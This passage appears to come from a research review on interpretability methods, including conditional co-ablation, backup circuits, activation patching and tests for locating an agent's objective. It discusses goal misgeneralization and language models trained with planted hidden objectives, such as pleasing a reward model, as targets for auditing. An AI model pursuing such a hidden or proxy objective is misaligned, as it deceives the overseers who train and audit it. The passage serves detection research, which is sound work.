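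The unit of analysis matters more. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each example of a task. A typical circuit drew 89% of its parts from a set that recurred in at least half the examples when the units were heads and MLP layers, but 4% when they were single neurons. The same model can therefore seem to use one mechanism or many, depending on how finely the researcher divides it. A circuit can also look better if the test is less strict about connections. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only those the search had selected, the accuracy of the common core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

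The two papers conflict mainly because they used different criteria for accepting circuits. Makou and colleagues chose settings that kept most of the model's accuracy, then tested whether each circuit worked on other words. Mahale accepted circuits under four different measures and tested whether they succeeded on the same sentences. Just over half of Mahale's circuits were accepted under comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much removing a circuit harms performance. A circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task alone. *Explanation Multiplicity* therefore shows how much an analyst's choices affect the result, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that circuits which pass a stricter test can be interchangeable.

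*CircuitKIT* (2026) gives another example of criteria giving different results. Under a patching measure, 12 circuits from several model families all recovered at least 91% of the behaviour, but the search would have seemed to fail on the Gemma models if measured by setting everything outside the circuit to zero.

### One goal described twice, or two goals?

None of these circuits contains an agent's goal, but the same ambiguity could arise in a search for one. Suppose one team studying the maze-solving mouse reports that its goal is in channel 55, and another reports that it is in all 11 cheese-tracking channels, including channel 55. Both teams have found the same goal, reaching the cheese, but the second has described it more completely. If a third team reports the activity that draws the mouse to the top-right corner, it has found a different goal. The mouse's behavior in the training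 mazes would not distinguish the two goals, because the cheese was always near that corner.

Two findings describe one goal if they refer to the same activity and predict the same behaviour wherever the agent might be. If they predict the same behaviour but refer to activities that can work independently, the agent has two copies of the goal. If their targets differ, their predictions will diverge wherever those targets lie in different directions.

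| What the teams have found | Training inputs | Inputs that separate the possible targets | After one team edits its finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, described twice | Same prediction | Same prediction | The other team's reading changes too |
| Two copies of one goal | Same prediction | Same prediction | The other copy may still favour the old target |
| Two goals | Same prediction | Different predictions | The other goal may still influence the agent |

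Some differences between descriptions never affect behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same evidence equally well, even with unlimited data, and examines which later uses of the reward this ambiguity would affect. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which behaviour is best. In CoinRun, however, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level favour different actions once the coin moves.

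Directions in a model's activity can be ambiguous in a similar way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider what happens when an experimenter adds a small vector v to the activity on input x:

change in logits ≈ J(x)v

J(x) is a matrix that describes how the later layers respond to small changes on input x. If J(x)u = 0 for some vector u, adding v + u has the same effect as adding the steering vector v alone. Two teams could then report different directions for one goal, and no steering test on that input would distinguish them. But J depends on the input, so the later layers may respond to u on another input, and the two directions will then have different effects.

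Venkatesh and Kurapath used two methods to extract directions for five traits. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite ways, yet steering with either led to similar sentiment scores. The scores would also be similar if neither direction had much effect, so this comparison alone does not show that both represent sentiment. The researchers also added random perpendicular vectors to a direction and got similar results across varied prompts, so the ambiguity is not limited to a few inputs. However, none of the traits was a goal that an agent pursues over many steps.

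Two circuits can carry the same goal and still make different predictions on new inputs, because one may be an incomplete description. In the largest Pythia model, circuits extracted from the rarer words scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones, even though the mechanism appeared to be the same. The kind of error helps to distinguish an incomplete circuit from one with a different goal. A circuit that makes an agent act incompetently on new inputs may be missing part of the goal, whereas two circuits that steer it competently to different targets carry different goals.

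## Which tests can find a backup that is silent until something fails?

An experimenter who studies only the working network may have no way to recognise a silent backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this for scores that rate one component at a time using only its activity, how much a tiny change in that activity would shift the output, and how much removing the component alone shifts the output. The proof compares the fully dormant backup described earlier with an equally active component that never influences the output. Every such score is the same for both, even though only the backup affects the output once the main route is gone.

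The proof applies to perfectly dormant backups, but real backups can leave other traces. In GPT-2 small, the eight backup name movers attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and this attention alone separates them from the rest very well. But to choose such a trace, the experimenter has to know what job the backup would do, which isn't known when searching for an unknown objective.

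### When separate damages do not add up

Removing two components together can reveal what removing them separately does not. Their interaction is the difference:

interaction = damage without both − (damage without A + damage without B)

Suppose a model favours the right answer by a margin of 3. Removing the main component lowers the margin by 0.3, removing its backup lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1.4. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, or 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. The table gives some simpler invented cases.

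| Components A and B | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main component and full backup | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Independent contributors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two steps of one chain | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Component and its eraser | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

In the last row, B is an eraser: it subtracts the 2 that A adds, so removing B alone raises the margin. An eraser can therefore have the same interaction with the main component as a backup. But once A is gone, removing a backup has a larger effect, while removing an eraser has a smaller effect because it has nothing left to cancel.

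In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers together lowers the margin by 0.28, and removing the eight backups together lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, so the interaction between the two groups is 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. The effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time add up to only 0.67, which gives the ratio of 1.9 mentioned earlier. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect is close to the sum.

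### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Conditional co-ablation tests every head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the components whose backups the experimenter wants to find.

1. Choose those components, which form the primary set. In the main experiment, they are the three name movers.
2. In the intact network, ablate each other head by itself and record how the logits of all possible next tokens change.
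3. Ablate the whole primary set and take the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each other head again and record the change from the new baseline.
5. For each head, subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Changes to tokens the model would rarely choose therefore count for little, and the experimenter does not need to know the right answer. An eraser whose effect shrinks after the removal gets a negative score, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking.

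If the primary set has one member and the experimenter measures damage instead of the variance, the growth in a head's effect equals the interaction defined above. With three members, the head can interact with each member, each pair and all three together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the change in the head's effect on the logits is the sum of all these interactions, so the experimenter does not have to test each combination. Interactions in opposite directions can cancel within that sum.

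For GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 runs per prompt, plus the intact run. Running it on 48 prompts took about six seconds on one graphics processor. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it took six minutes.

### How many known backups it finds

The main test measured how well different rankings separate the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads. It used ROC-AUC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. The score of 0.60 reported earlier for single ablations is also a ROC-AUC.

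| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Testing heads only in the damaged network also picks out heads that were important before the damage. Subtracting their earlier importance corrects for this, but the top eight heads still included only four of the documented backups, and the top 20 included six. The method therefore gives an experimenter candidates to investigate, not a complete backup circuit. Some of the unlabelled candidates may be real backups, since unlabelled heads supplied about half of the recovery in this network.

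The labels came from experiments that removed the name movers, so they could favour a method that does the same. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore defines a second group of five heads without removing anything. These heads attend to the correct name and copy names, but contribute little in the intact network. Conditional co-ablation separated them from the rest with a score of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five were among the documented backups, so the two tests are not fully independent.

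The result also depends on removing the right components. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the experimenters chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage caused, size of output shift and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

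Another test measured incompleteness the way Wang and colleagues had. It removed the same heads, in this case the name movers, from the whole model and from a circuit running alone, then compared how far the margin fell in each. When the circuit had no backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads cut the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. However, adding heads chosen only for their effect after the removal cut it to 0.18, though just one of them was a documented backup, so a circuit can respond to damage by the right amount while containing the wrong heads.

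Conditional co-ablation has a clear advantage on the task with Mary and John, but it is uncertain how far that advantage extends, because the evidence from other tasks is weaker. The experimenters removed four different kinds of head, using three prompt formats for each, and checked whether heads with higher scores did more of the repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four main heads that continue repeated patterns, along with ten more heads chosen by a different method each time. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation always added more damage than random heads did, but the ten chosen by a gradient-based ranking of the intact network added slightly more damage on average than conditional co-ablation's ten.

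### Restoring a signal as well as removing it

Activation patching can be done in two directions. Noising copies activity from a corrupted input into a normal run, and denoising copies normal activity into a corrupted run. Chen and colleagues work out what each can find when two components feed a third.

If a component needs signals from two others (an AND gate), noising either signal does damage, but denoising only one restores nothing, so denoising can miss part of the gate. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one does no damage, so noising can miss part of the gate.

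Most circuit searches use noising. Chen and colleagues changed three search methods to use both noising and denoising, and compared circuits with equal numbers of connections. Removing the new circuits from GPT-2 small did more damage than removing the old ones, which suggests that fewer alternatives remained in the model. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. With one method, 1,000-connection circuits for the Mary and John task differed by about 90 fewer connections on average. Some of the disagreement between circuits described in the previous section may therefore arise because each search keeps a different branch of the same OR gate. The new circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the old ones when run alone, so this common test would not have revealed the improvement.

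Denoising works for alternatives that are all active in the normal run, but not for a backup that is silent there. Suppose s is 1 on a normal input and 0 on a corrupted one, and that either component below can produce the output:

main = s

backup = s × (1 − main)

The main component's activity is 1 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted input, while the backup's is 0 on both. Denoising copies a component's activity from the normal run into the corrupted run. Copying the main component's activity restores the output, so denoising finds a main component that ablation would miss. Copying the backup's activity has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0. The experimenter could instead copy the backup's activity from a run without the main component, but that requires identifying the main component first.

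### Freezing the components that respond

Freezing a suspected backup means removing the main component and keeping the backup's output as it was in the intact run. In GPT-2 small, freezing the eight documented backups removed a further 0.57 of the margin, and freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest removed 0.90. Freezing eight random heads removed 0.27 on average, but the amount varied widely.

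A larger loss does not mean a better set of backups. Freezing the eight heads that the best gradient-based estimate ranked highest produced a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. An opposing head may explain such a result, because when frozen it keeps pushing against the answer at full strength even though the signal it normally opposes has gone. One such head, 10.7, repeatedly appeared in the top eight of a ranking that produced a loss of 1.62.

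Freezing can also mislead if the backup has a different goal. When controller B of the toy agent favours right, removing A moves the margin for going left from +2 to −2, and freezing B as well brings it back to 0, closer to the original behaviour. An experimenter looking for further loss would conclude that B does no repair. Conditional co-ablation would still detect B, because removing B has no effect while A is intact but shifts the margin by 2 once A is gone. The co-ablation score measures only the size of the effect, so the experimenter would then have to check which way B steers.

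Measuring direct effects by freezing every later component can identify the main component but not its backup, because the frozen backup cannot respond.

### Gradients that cancel

Some models have too many components to ablate one at a time. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching estimates all their effects together from the gradient, which says how fast the output changes as each activation changes:

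estimated effect = (activation on the other input − activation on this input) × gradient

For each pair of inputs, the calculation takes two runs of the model and one backward pass for the gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that the estimate can be far too small in two situations. In the first, an attention weight is so close to its limit that a tiny change hardly moves it, although a large change would. In the second, a component's direct effect and the response of later components nearly cancel.

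Suppose removing a component directly lowers a score by 1.00 and later components restore 0.90, so the true loss is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the recovery by a tenth, at 0.99, the estimated loss is only 0.01. A correction called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. When it blocks the repairing layer, the estimate is 1.00. In a 12-layer model where a single layer does all the repair, GradDrop's average is about 0.10, ten times the uncorrected estimate.

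Kramár and colleagues tested this on a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B. GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that the plain estimate had badly underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if later components were cancelling them. The benefit was smaller when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varied between prompts.

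AtP*, the method that includes these corrections, can therefore detect a main component whose importance self-repair has hidden. But blocking a gradient does not change the network's activity, so a backup with no influence in the intact network still scores zero. GradDrop scored 0.665 in the earlier table. When the experimenters instead took the difference between its scores with and without the name movers, the result rose to 0.938, almost matching conditional co-ablation. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing the two states, and the gradient estimates were accurate enough for that comparison.

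Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical check for overlooked components. It removes random groups of components and estimates the largest single effect the search could have missed. The check assumes that separate effects roughly add up, and backups violate that assumption.

### Replacement values and partial removal

An ablation can do damage unrelated to lost information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates deletion, where the network loses information about the input, from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later components. The value might make the network treat the input as a different one, or it might create a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

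To limit spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average across the task's inputs. Zero is also a constant, so both methods delete the same information about the input, and any extra damage from zero ablation must come from spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

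Optimal constants, the replacement values that harm the network's performance least, could help rule out false interactions, in which two misleading values disrupt the network more together than separately. They do not reveal a silent backup in the intact network, and they may even make the main component harder to find. Later components can respond freely during the search for these constants, so the search may select the value that triggers the most compensation.

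The choice of replacement also affects the comparison in the earlier table, which used zero ablation. With mean ablation, the score for removing heads one at a time rises from 0.603 to 0.753, well above the best gradient-based estimate. The score for conditional co-ablation rises from 0.941 to 0.974, so it keeps a clear lead, but a smaller one than with zero ablation.

A graded experiment weakens the main component in steps instead of removing it outright. The dose law of Ahmad and colleagues describes responses that grow in proportion to the weakening, but their experiment on GPT-2 small left one name mover able to respond. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the result of weakening all three name movers together.

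| Share of the name movers' output removed | Margin | Size of a backup's output, relative to the intact network | Loss from then removing one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.104 |

*The last two columns are averages over the eight backups.*

The backups responded from the first step, and their importance grew by almost the same amount at each step. This favours a proportional response over a switch that turns on only after a large loss. However, the figures are averages over many prompts, and averaging could hide a switch on each prompt, as noted earlier.

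An experimenter could start by weakening the main component by a quarter, which keeps the network closer to its normal state than full removal would. The experiment should still end with full removal, because some backups may respond only when the component is completely gone.

### Learned directions that do too much

An experimenter might also look for a hidden mechanism by using training to find any part of the network's activity that can change the output. Distributed alignment search learns a single direction in that activity. It runs the model on one input, replaces the activity along the direction with its value from another input, and adjusts the direction until the output is as close as possible to the output for the second input.

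*Whose Effect Is It?* compares the effect of such learned directions with that of copying the entire activity state at the same place. Across six models with up to a billion parameters, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the full copy at 16,489 of 18,221 places. This is counterintuitive, because the entire state includes the part along the direction.

This can happen in a state of just two numbers. Suppose the second input raises the first number by 1 and leaves the other unchanged, and the output rises by 1 when either number rises by 1. Copying the whole state then raises the output by 1. Copying only along a slanted direction can instead raise the first number by 0.85 and the second by 0.35, which raises the output by about 1.2. But the second number was the same on both inputs, so the extra effect comes from a change the network did not make itself. Training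 that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. When the researchers trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. The direction's effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the whole input. An experimenter could still mistake such a place for a dormant backup.

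Copying the whole state can also miss a real backup, because later layers may ignore the backup's output while the main component works. *Whose Effect Is It?* leaves open whether ordinary inputs can activate the routes that learned directions use. One could investigate this by removing the main component and copying the whole state again. If the copy now changes the output, the network can use the information at that place without help from a trained direction. All these measurements come from swapping activity between inputs, so they do not show how much learned directions might exaggerate the effect of an ablation.

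### Where to start, and how many combinations to try

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from. If the backup compensates completely, ordinary ablation will not find one, although direct effects or denoising might. The set can be incomplete. Starting from one name mover gave a score of 0.94, and two gave 0.97. Including wrong heads does more harm than leaving out correct ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

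A search for backup goals would face the same requirement. In the maze-solving mouse, the 11 cheese-tracking channels would be a natural primary set, and an experimenter could remove them and look for other channels that gain influence over the mouse's moves. Since those 11 channels probably do not carry the whole cheese goal, some of the channels found this way might be part of the main representation, not backups. The experimenter would also need to follow the mouse over whole routes, because a component that changes one move might not determine where the mouse ends up.

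Without a primary set, the experimenter has to test combinations of components because, as Mueller argues, removing one at a time misses redundant causes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At the speed reported for conditional co-ablation, one GPU could test all the pairs in a few minutes and all the triples in about three hours. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 1,024 heads, so its 523,776 pairs would take about a day and its roughly 178 million triples about a year. A blind search for the three name movers and eight backups together would be infeasible even in GPT-2 small, which has roughly 9 quadrillion sets of eleven heads.

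Testing only pairs makes the search feasible, and it sometimes works. When the experimenters added up each head's pairwise interactions with the three known name movers, they recovered the backups with a score of 0.927. But if three components can each produce a behaviour alone, removing any two of them leaves the behaviour intact, and an experimenter who tests every pair will miss all three.

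## How should a claim to have located an objective be tested?

Conditional co-ablation and related methods rank components by how much they change an output. A component may rank highly because it carries the goal, detects walls, or keeps later layers in their normal range. To test a claim about an objective, an experimenter has to change the located representation and watch where the agent goes. The maze study by Mini and colleagues comes closest to the procedure set out here, although it did not search for backups.

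### Situations that separate the goals

The experimenter first needs situations in which pursuing the candidate goals leads to different actions, because in any other situation the agent does the same thing whichever goal it is pursuing. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define such situations for a true goal and a proxy goal that resembles it in training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every ideal way of pursuing the proxy is also ideal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some ideal way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. For the maze-solving mouse, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing.

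This definition is meant for training, so it covers only whether pursuing the proxy reduces true reward. A test requires the stricter condition that, at some square, no move is best under both goals.

Random samples from the training environment may contain very few situations where the true goal and a proxy call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can then pursue the proxy everywhere and still be close to optimal. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the goals differ on one level in a thousand, the agent loses at most 0.001 on average. They therefore train agents against an adversary that picks levels where the agent scores far below the maximum possible. An experimenter who doesn't know the rival goal could use the same kind of adversary to find test levels, provided the true goal's reward is reliable on those levels.

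Fixing the test cases in advance also helps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) did this to distinguish a model that plans for the final outcome from one that values only the next piece of information, using cases in which the two differ by a clear margin.

An experimenter who can freely design an agent's environments can learn a lot about its objective from behaviour alone. In an example from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent prefers place y to place x once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows how much it values one relative to the other. An experimenter who could build any environment would need few experiments to estimate the whole reward function. But Arghal and colleagues point out that such results assume an agent that sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly. The results also assume that the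 agent has the same reward function in every environment, which would be wrong for a network in which different goals take control in different environments.

### Retargeting and its ceiling

Next, the experimenter edits the located representation so that it encodes a different target, and records how often the agent goes there. Suppose it does so in 55% of runs. The edit may have captured only part of the goal, or the agent may be so poor at mazes that it would hardly do better with a real target in that place. Moving the real target shows how well the agent could do, which sets a ceiling. The agent may also end up at the chosen place without any edit, which sets a floor. The useful figure is

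share of ceiling = (rate after the edit − rate with no change) / (rate after moving the real target − rate with no change)

If the agent reaches the place 10% of the time with no change, 55% of the time with the edit, and 70% of the time when the real target is there, the edit produces 45 of the 60 percentage points that the real target adds, or 75%.

In the maze study, real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did. Mini and colleagues also found that retargeting worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner, perhaps because the corner's attraction counteracted the edit. Since the corner can also draw the mouse away from real cheese, the experimenter should measure how strongly real cheese attracts the mouse at each square and use that as the ceiling for edits there.

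A result below the ceiling may mean that other components carry the goal, or only that the edit was crude. The experimenter can make the second explanation less likely by copying in activity from a run with the real target in the new place. The experimenter can also do the reverse, moving the real target while holding the located representation at its old value. If the agent still goes to the new place, the target's position is influencing its behaviour by another route. A result well above the ceiling suggests that the edit drives the network in a way that no real target does.

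The measurement has to show movement towards the new target, not just a change in behaviour. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced internal representations in a system that controls a robot's arms and found that the planned movements changed. It did not conclude that the goal had transferred, partly because only two usable comparisons involved different target objects. Its measure is the change in

distance to the old target − distance to the new target

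An arm's final distance from the old target minus its distance from the new one can be a misleading measure of whether an edit has redirected the arm. Suppose the arm would normally end 10 cm from the old target and 30 cm from the new one, and after the edit it ends 25 cm and 35 cm away. The measure rises from −20 to −10, although the arm ends farther from both targets.

One test is to steer the agent toward a target or route it would not otherwise choose. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers built Sokoban levels with a shortcut and edited the agent's plan to make it take a longer route. An agent that takes the longer route is probably following the edited plan.

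### Removing the representation

Retargeting shows what the representation can do while it is active. To learn what else can steer the agent, the experimenter has to remove the representation, preferably by replacing its activity with activity from a run with no target. The agent may then become aimless, carry on as before or head for something else.

If the exclusivity claim is true, emptying the representation should leave the agent aimless, but general damage can produce the same behaviour. Arghal and colleagues raise this problem for behavioural tests, where an agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks a goal. The experimenter can check by writing a new target into the emptied representation. If the agent goes to the new target efficiently, it can still navigate, and the removal took away only its original target.

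If the agent carries on as before once the representation is disabled, the representation may be irrelevant or may have a complete backup. If the agent heads for something else, it has a second goal, which may have been inactive until then or may have been competing all along, as the corner does for the mouse. Giving the intact agent a choice that does not affect the located goal can help distinguish an inactive second goal from a competing one, because only a competing goal can influence that choice. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test using mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The language model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

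### Removing what took over

If the agent still pursues a target after the removal, the experimenter uses a method such as conditional co-ablation to look for components that have gained influence, and removes them too. If the agent then becomes aimless, it probably depended on those components, unless removing so much has broken it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a check for this kind of damage in GPT-2 small. After removing the name movers and eight more heads, it measured how far the model's predictions shifted on unrelated text (0 means no shift). The shift was 0.09 when the eight were documented backups, 0.14 when they were chosen by conditional co-ablation, and 0.24 when they were random. It rose to 0.47 when they were chosen only because they mattered after the first removal, so that method had picked up components the model uses generally. An equivalent check for an agent would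 use a task that doesn't involve the goal under investigation.

### Situations where the representation is naturally weak

Ablation may not reproduce what happens when the environment makes a representation inactive. The experimenter should therefore also search normal runs for situations where the target is present but the located activity is weak, and see where the unedited agent goes. Such situations probably exist, since GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes copy the name in ordinary text with nothing ablated.

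In the Sokoban network, a channel's control over the agent can depend heavily on the situation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, edited channels to change the agent's next move. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, but editing those for the agent's own movement worked only 53.2% of the time. They explain that the second group matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, and their test did not separate the two cases. The average over all moves therefore understated how much control these channels have when the agent is not pushing a box.

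### The procedure on the toy agent

The toy agent has two controllers, A and B. A normally steers left, and a red sign in the room keeps A active. The table shows the test results for five possible agents. In the fourth agent, B adds whatever is needed to keep the margin for "left" at 2.

| What the agent contains | A retargeted to "right" | A removed | B removed | A retargeted, sign missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
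| A only | Right | Still | – | Still |
| B steers left when A is silent | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| B steers right when A is silent | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| B makes up any shortfall | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| B always steers left and A has no influence | Left | Left | Still | Left |

Retargeting succeeds completely in the first three agents, reaching 100% of the ceiling if moving a real target would also reverse A. This shows that A can steer the agent while the sign is present, but A is the sole controller only in the first agent. Removing A distinguishes the three agents. If the agent stands still and passes the check for general damage, the experimenter can say that nothing else took over under that ablation in that room. If it keeps going left, the claim that A alone controls the agent is false. If it turns right, the experimenter has found a second goal that needs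 to be tested separately.

The last two agents respond identically to everything done to A, so an experimenter might rule out A in both. The experimenter can tell them apart by removing B while leaving A intact, because only the agent in which A has no influence will stand still. This requires finding B first, which is why the experimenter searches after removing A.

Removing both controllers leaves all of these agents standing still. An agent that kept moving would have a third controller. An agent that keeps going left after A is removed also needs testing in rooms where the possible goals on the left are moved to different places, because B may be steering it toward something that only happens to be on the left in this room.

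### Networks with a planted objective

A procedure for locating an objective needs testing on networks whose objective the experimenters already know. In his talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described building toy models with embedded rewards to see whether interpretability probes could recover those rewards. It was very easy to find how the first models planned, and he came to regard them as unrealistic. He then turned to training a network on Sokoban, and avoided language models because their goals seemed hard to probe for.

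Experimenters know which reward they used to train a network, but not what the network learned from it. In the Sokoban network, the strength of a planned route does not reflect the reward's penalty for each step. A test that accepted only the training reward as the right answer would therefore have rejected an accurate description of that network.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found a similar gap in tasks whose reward depends on a hidden state that the experimenters know. In one class of these tasks, a probe failed to recover that state from the trained agent in 86 of 103 cases. Even an agent that is given its goal as an input may pursue something slightly different. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers made a patch of the environment resemble the goal in the agent's internal representation, and the agent often detoured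 through the patch on its way to the real goal.

A method for locating objectives could be tested on pairs of networks trained to behave in predictably different ways. *Agentic In-Context Learning* found that rewarding the final outcome made a model behave like a far-sighted planner, while rewarding each step for its immediate value made it behave like a short-sighted one. The method should give different answers for these two networks.

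Researchers have also planted objectives in language models. In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams correctly identified a hidden objective to please the model that scores answers during training. But success may depend on how the objective was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small language models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the methods so that versions of the same quirk showed up about equally often, but how easily the quirk could be detected from a model's internals still varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to detect when they were mixed into the model's normal training, or learned from the answers of another model that had them, than when they were added after normal training.

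A method that works on an artificially obvious objective may fail on one that arose on its own. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes that a test model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have natural-looking outputs and activations. By that paper's account, the auditing-game paper reported only the first of these.

Existing benchmarks with known circuits are not enough to test such a claim. InterpBench supplies small models with planted mechanisms, but planting a mechanism does not necessarily plant a backup for it. GPT-2 small has documented backups, but researchers discovered them rather than planting them. A suitable benchmark would contain matched agents: one with a single controller, one with an additional copy of the controller, one with a backup that has a different goal, and one with an eraser. Its builders would have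 to confirm by intervention that training had produced the intended arrangement in each agent, then hide which agent was which from whoever ran the tests.

### Does ablation create the behaviour it finds?

Ablation can put a network into states it never reaches on its own, so a second goal that appears after a removal might be a product of the damage. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that ablation can distort even comparisons between circuits. They took pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the one that better reproduced the model's answers also did better on a standard score. On a year-comparison task, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation.

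The problem also arose on an InterpBench task whose mechanism was known. Zero ablation favoured the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons between that mechanism and an altered version. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected errors of this kind, the preference reversed in 96. Their measure of which circuit is better uses resample ablation, so it isn't free of distortion, but the choice of replacement values clearly matters.

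Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions close to normal activity, for instance by freezing the rescaling step or avoiding zero ablation. Taufeeque and colleagues took a similar precaution when they wiped the memory of the Sokoban network's path channels. These precautions reduce the risk that ablation itself creates the second goal, but the best test is to observe the unedited agent in situations where the representation is naturally weak. If the agent pursues the second goal there, ablation did not create that goal.

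### Does partial repair make backups harmless?

Repair is usually incomplete, so ablation should often still find the main carrier of a goal, as Rushing and Nanda argue for circuits. This doesn't show that the main carrier is the only one, because a partial backup can still determine what the agent does. If A adds 2 to the score for "left" and a backup restores only 0.5, the agent still goes left after A is removed. The experimenter should record both the margin, which shows A's contribution, and the destination, which shows whether the backup is sufficient.

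### Could one upstream point control every copy?

If every copy of a goal gets its target from the same earlier point, an experimenter could edit that point instead of each copy. In the toy agent, if both controllers read the target's position from a single variable, u, changing u would redirect both.

Mueller gives a condition, due to Halpern, under which an effect must depend on a cause if the effect depends on an intermediate point and that point depends on the cause. The intermediate point must lie on every path from the cause to the effect, and the cause must be able to give it any of its possible values. He sees no reason to expect heads or neurons to be such bottlenecks. The whole residual stream at one layer is a bottleneck if it includes every token position, since information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones, but it also carries everything else the model is computing.

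The coding model studied by Sen Sharma and colleagues gives some reason to look upstream anyway. Its 122 goal heads are spread over layers 28 to 55, yet the researchers could detect which task the model was about to code by passing a single residual-stream activation through the heads' weights and averaging the resulting directions. Information used by many heads can therefore be readable at one point, though editing that point might not redirect all of them. To test a proposed bottleneck, an experimenter can edit it, remove the main carrier downstream, and see whether the agent still pursues the new target.

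Even a bottleneck that carries all of a network's information about a target may hold only the target's position, not the tendency to pursue it. The mouse gets all its information about the cheese from the picture of the maze, so moving the cheese in the picture changes every copy of the cheese's location in the network. The mouse can still head for the corner, because its tendency to go there comes from its weights.

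### What if there is no single objective?

Some agents may have only reflexes, as the Craftax agent seems to, or several goals that govern different situations. The procedure can reveal this, because an edit would redirect the agent in some situations but not others, and removing the same activity would have different effects in different situations. The experimenter should then report which activity steers the agent towards what, and in which situations, without choosing one item as the real objective. The procedure works less well if the goal lies in the connections that the weights form, since there may be no activation to retarget. The experimenter would then have to edit the weights.

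### What a finite search can establish

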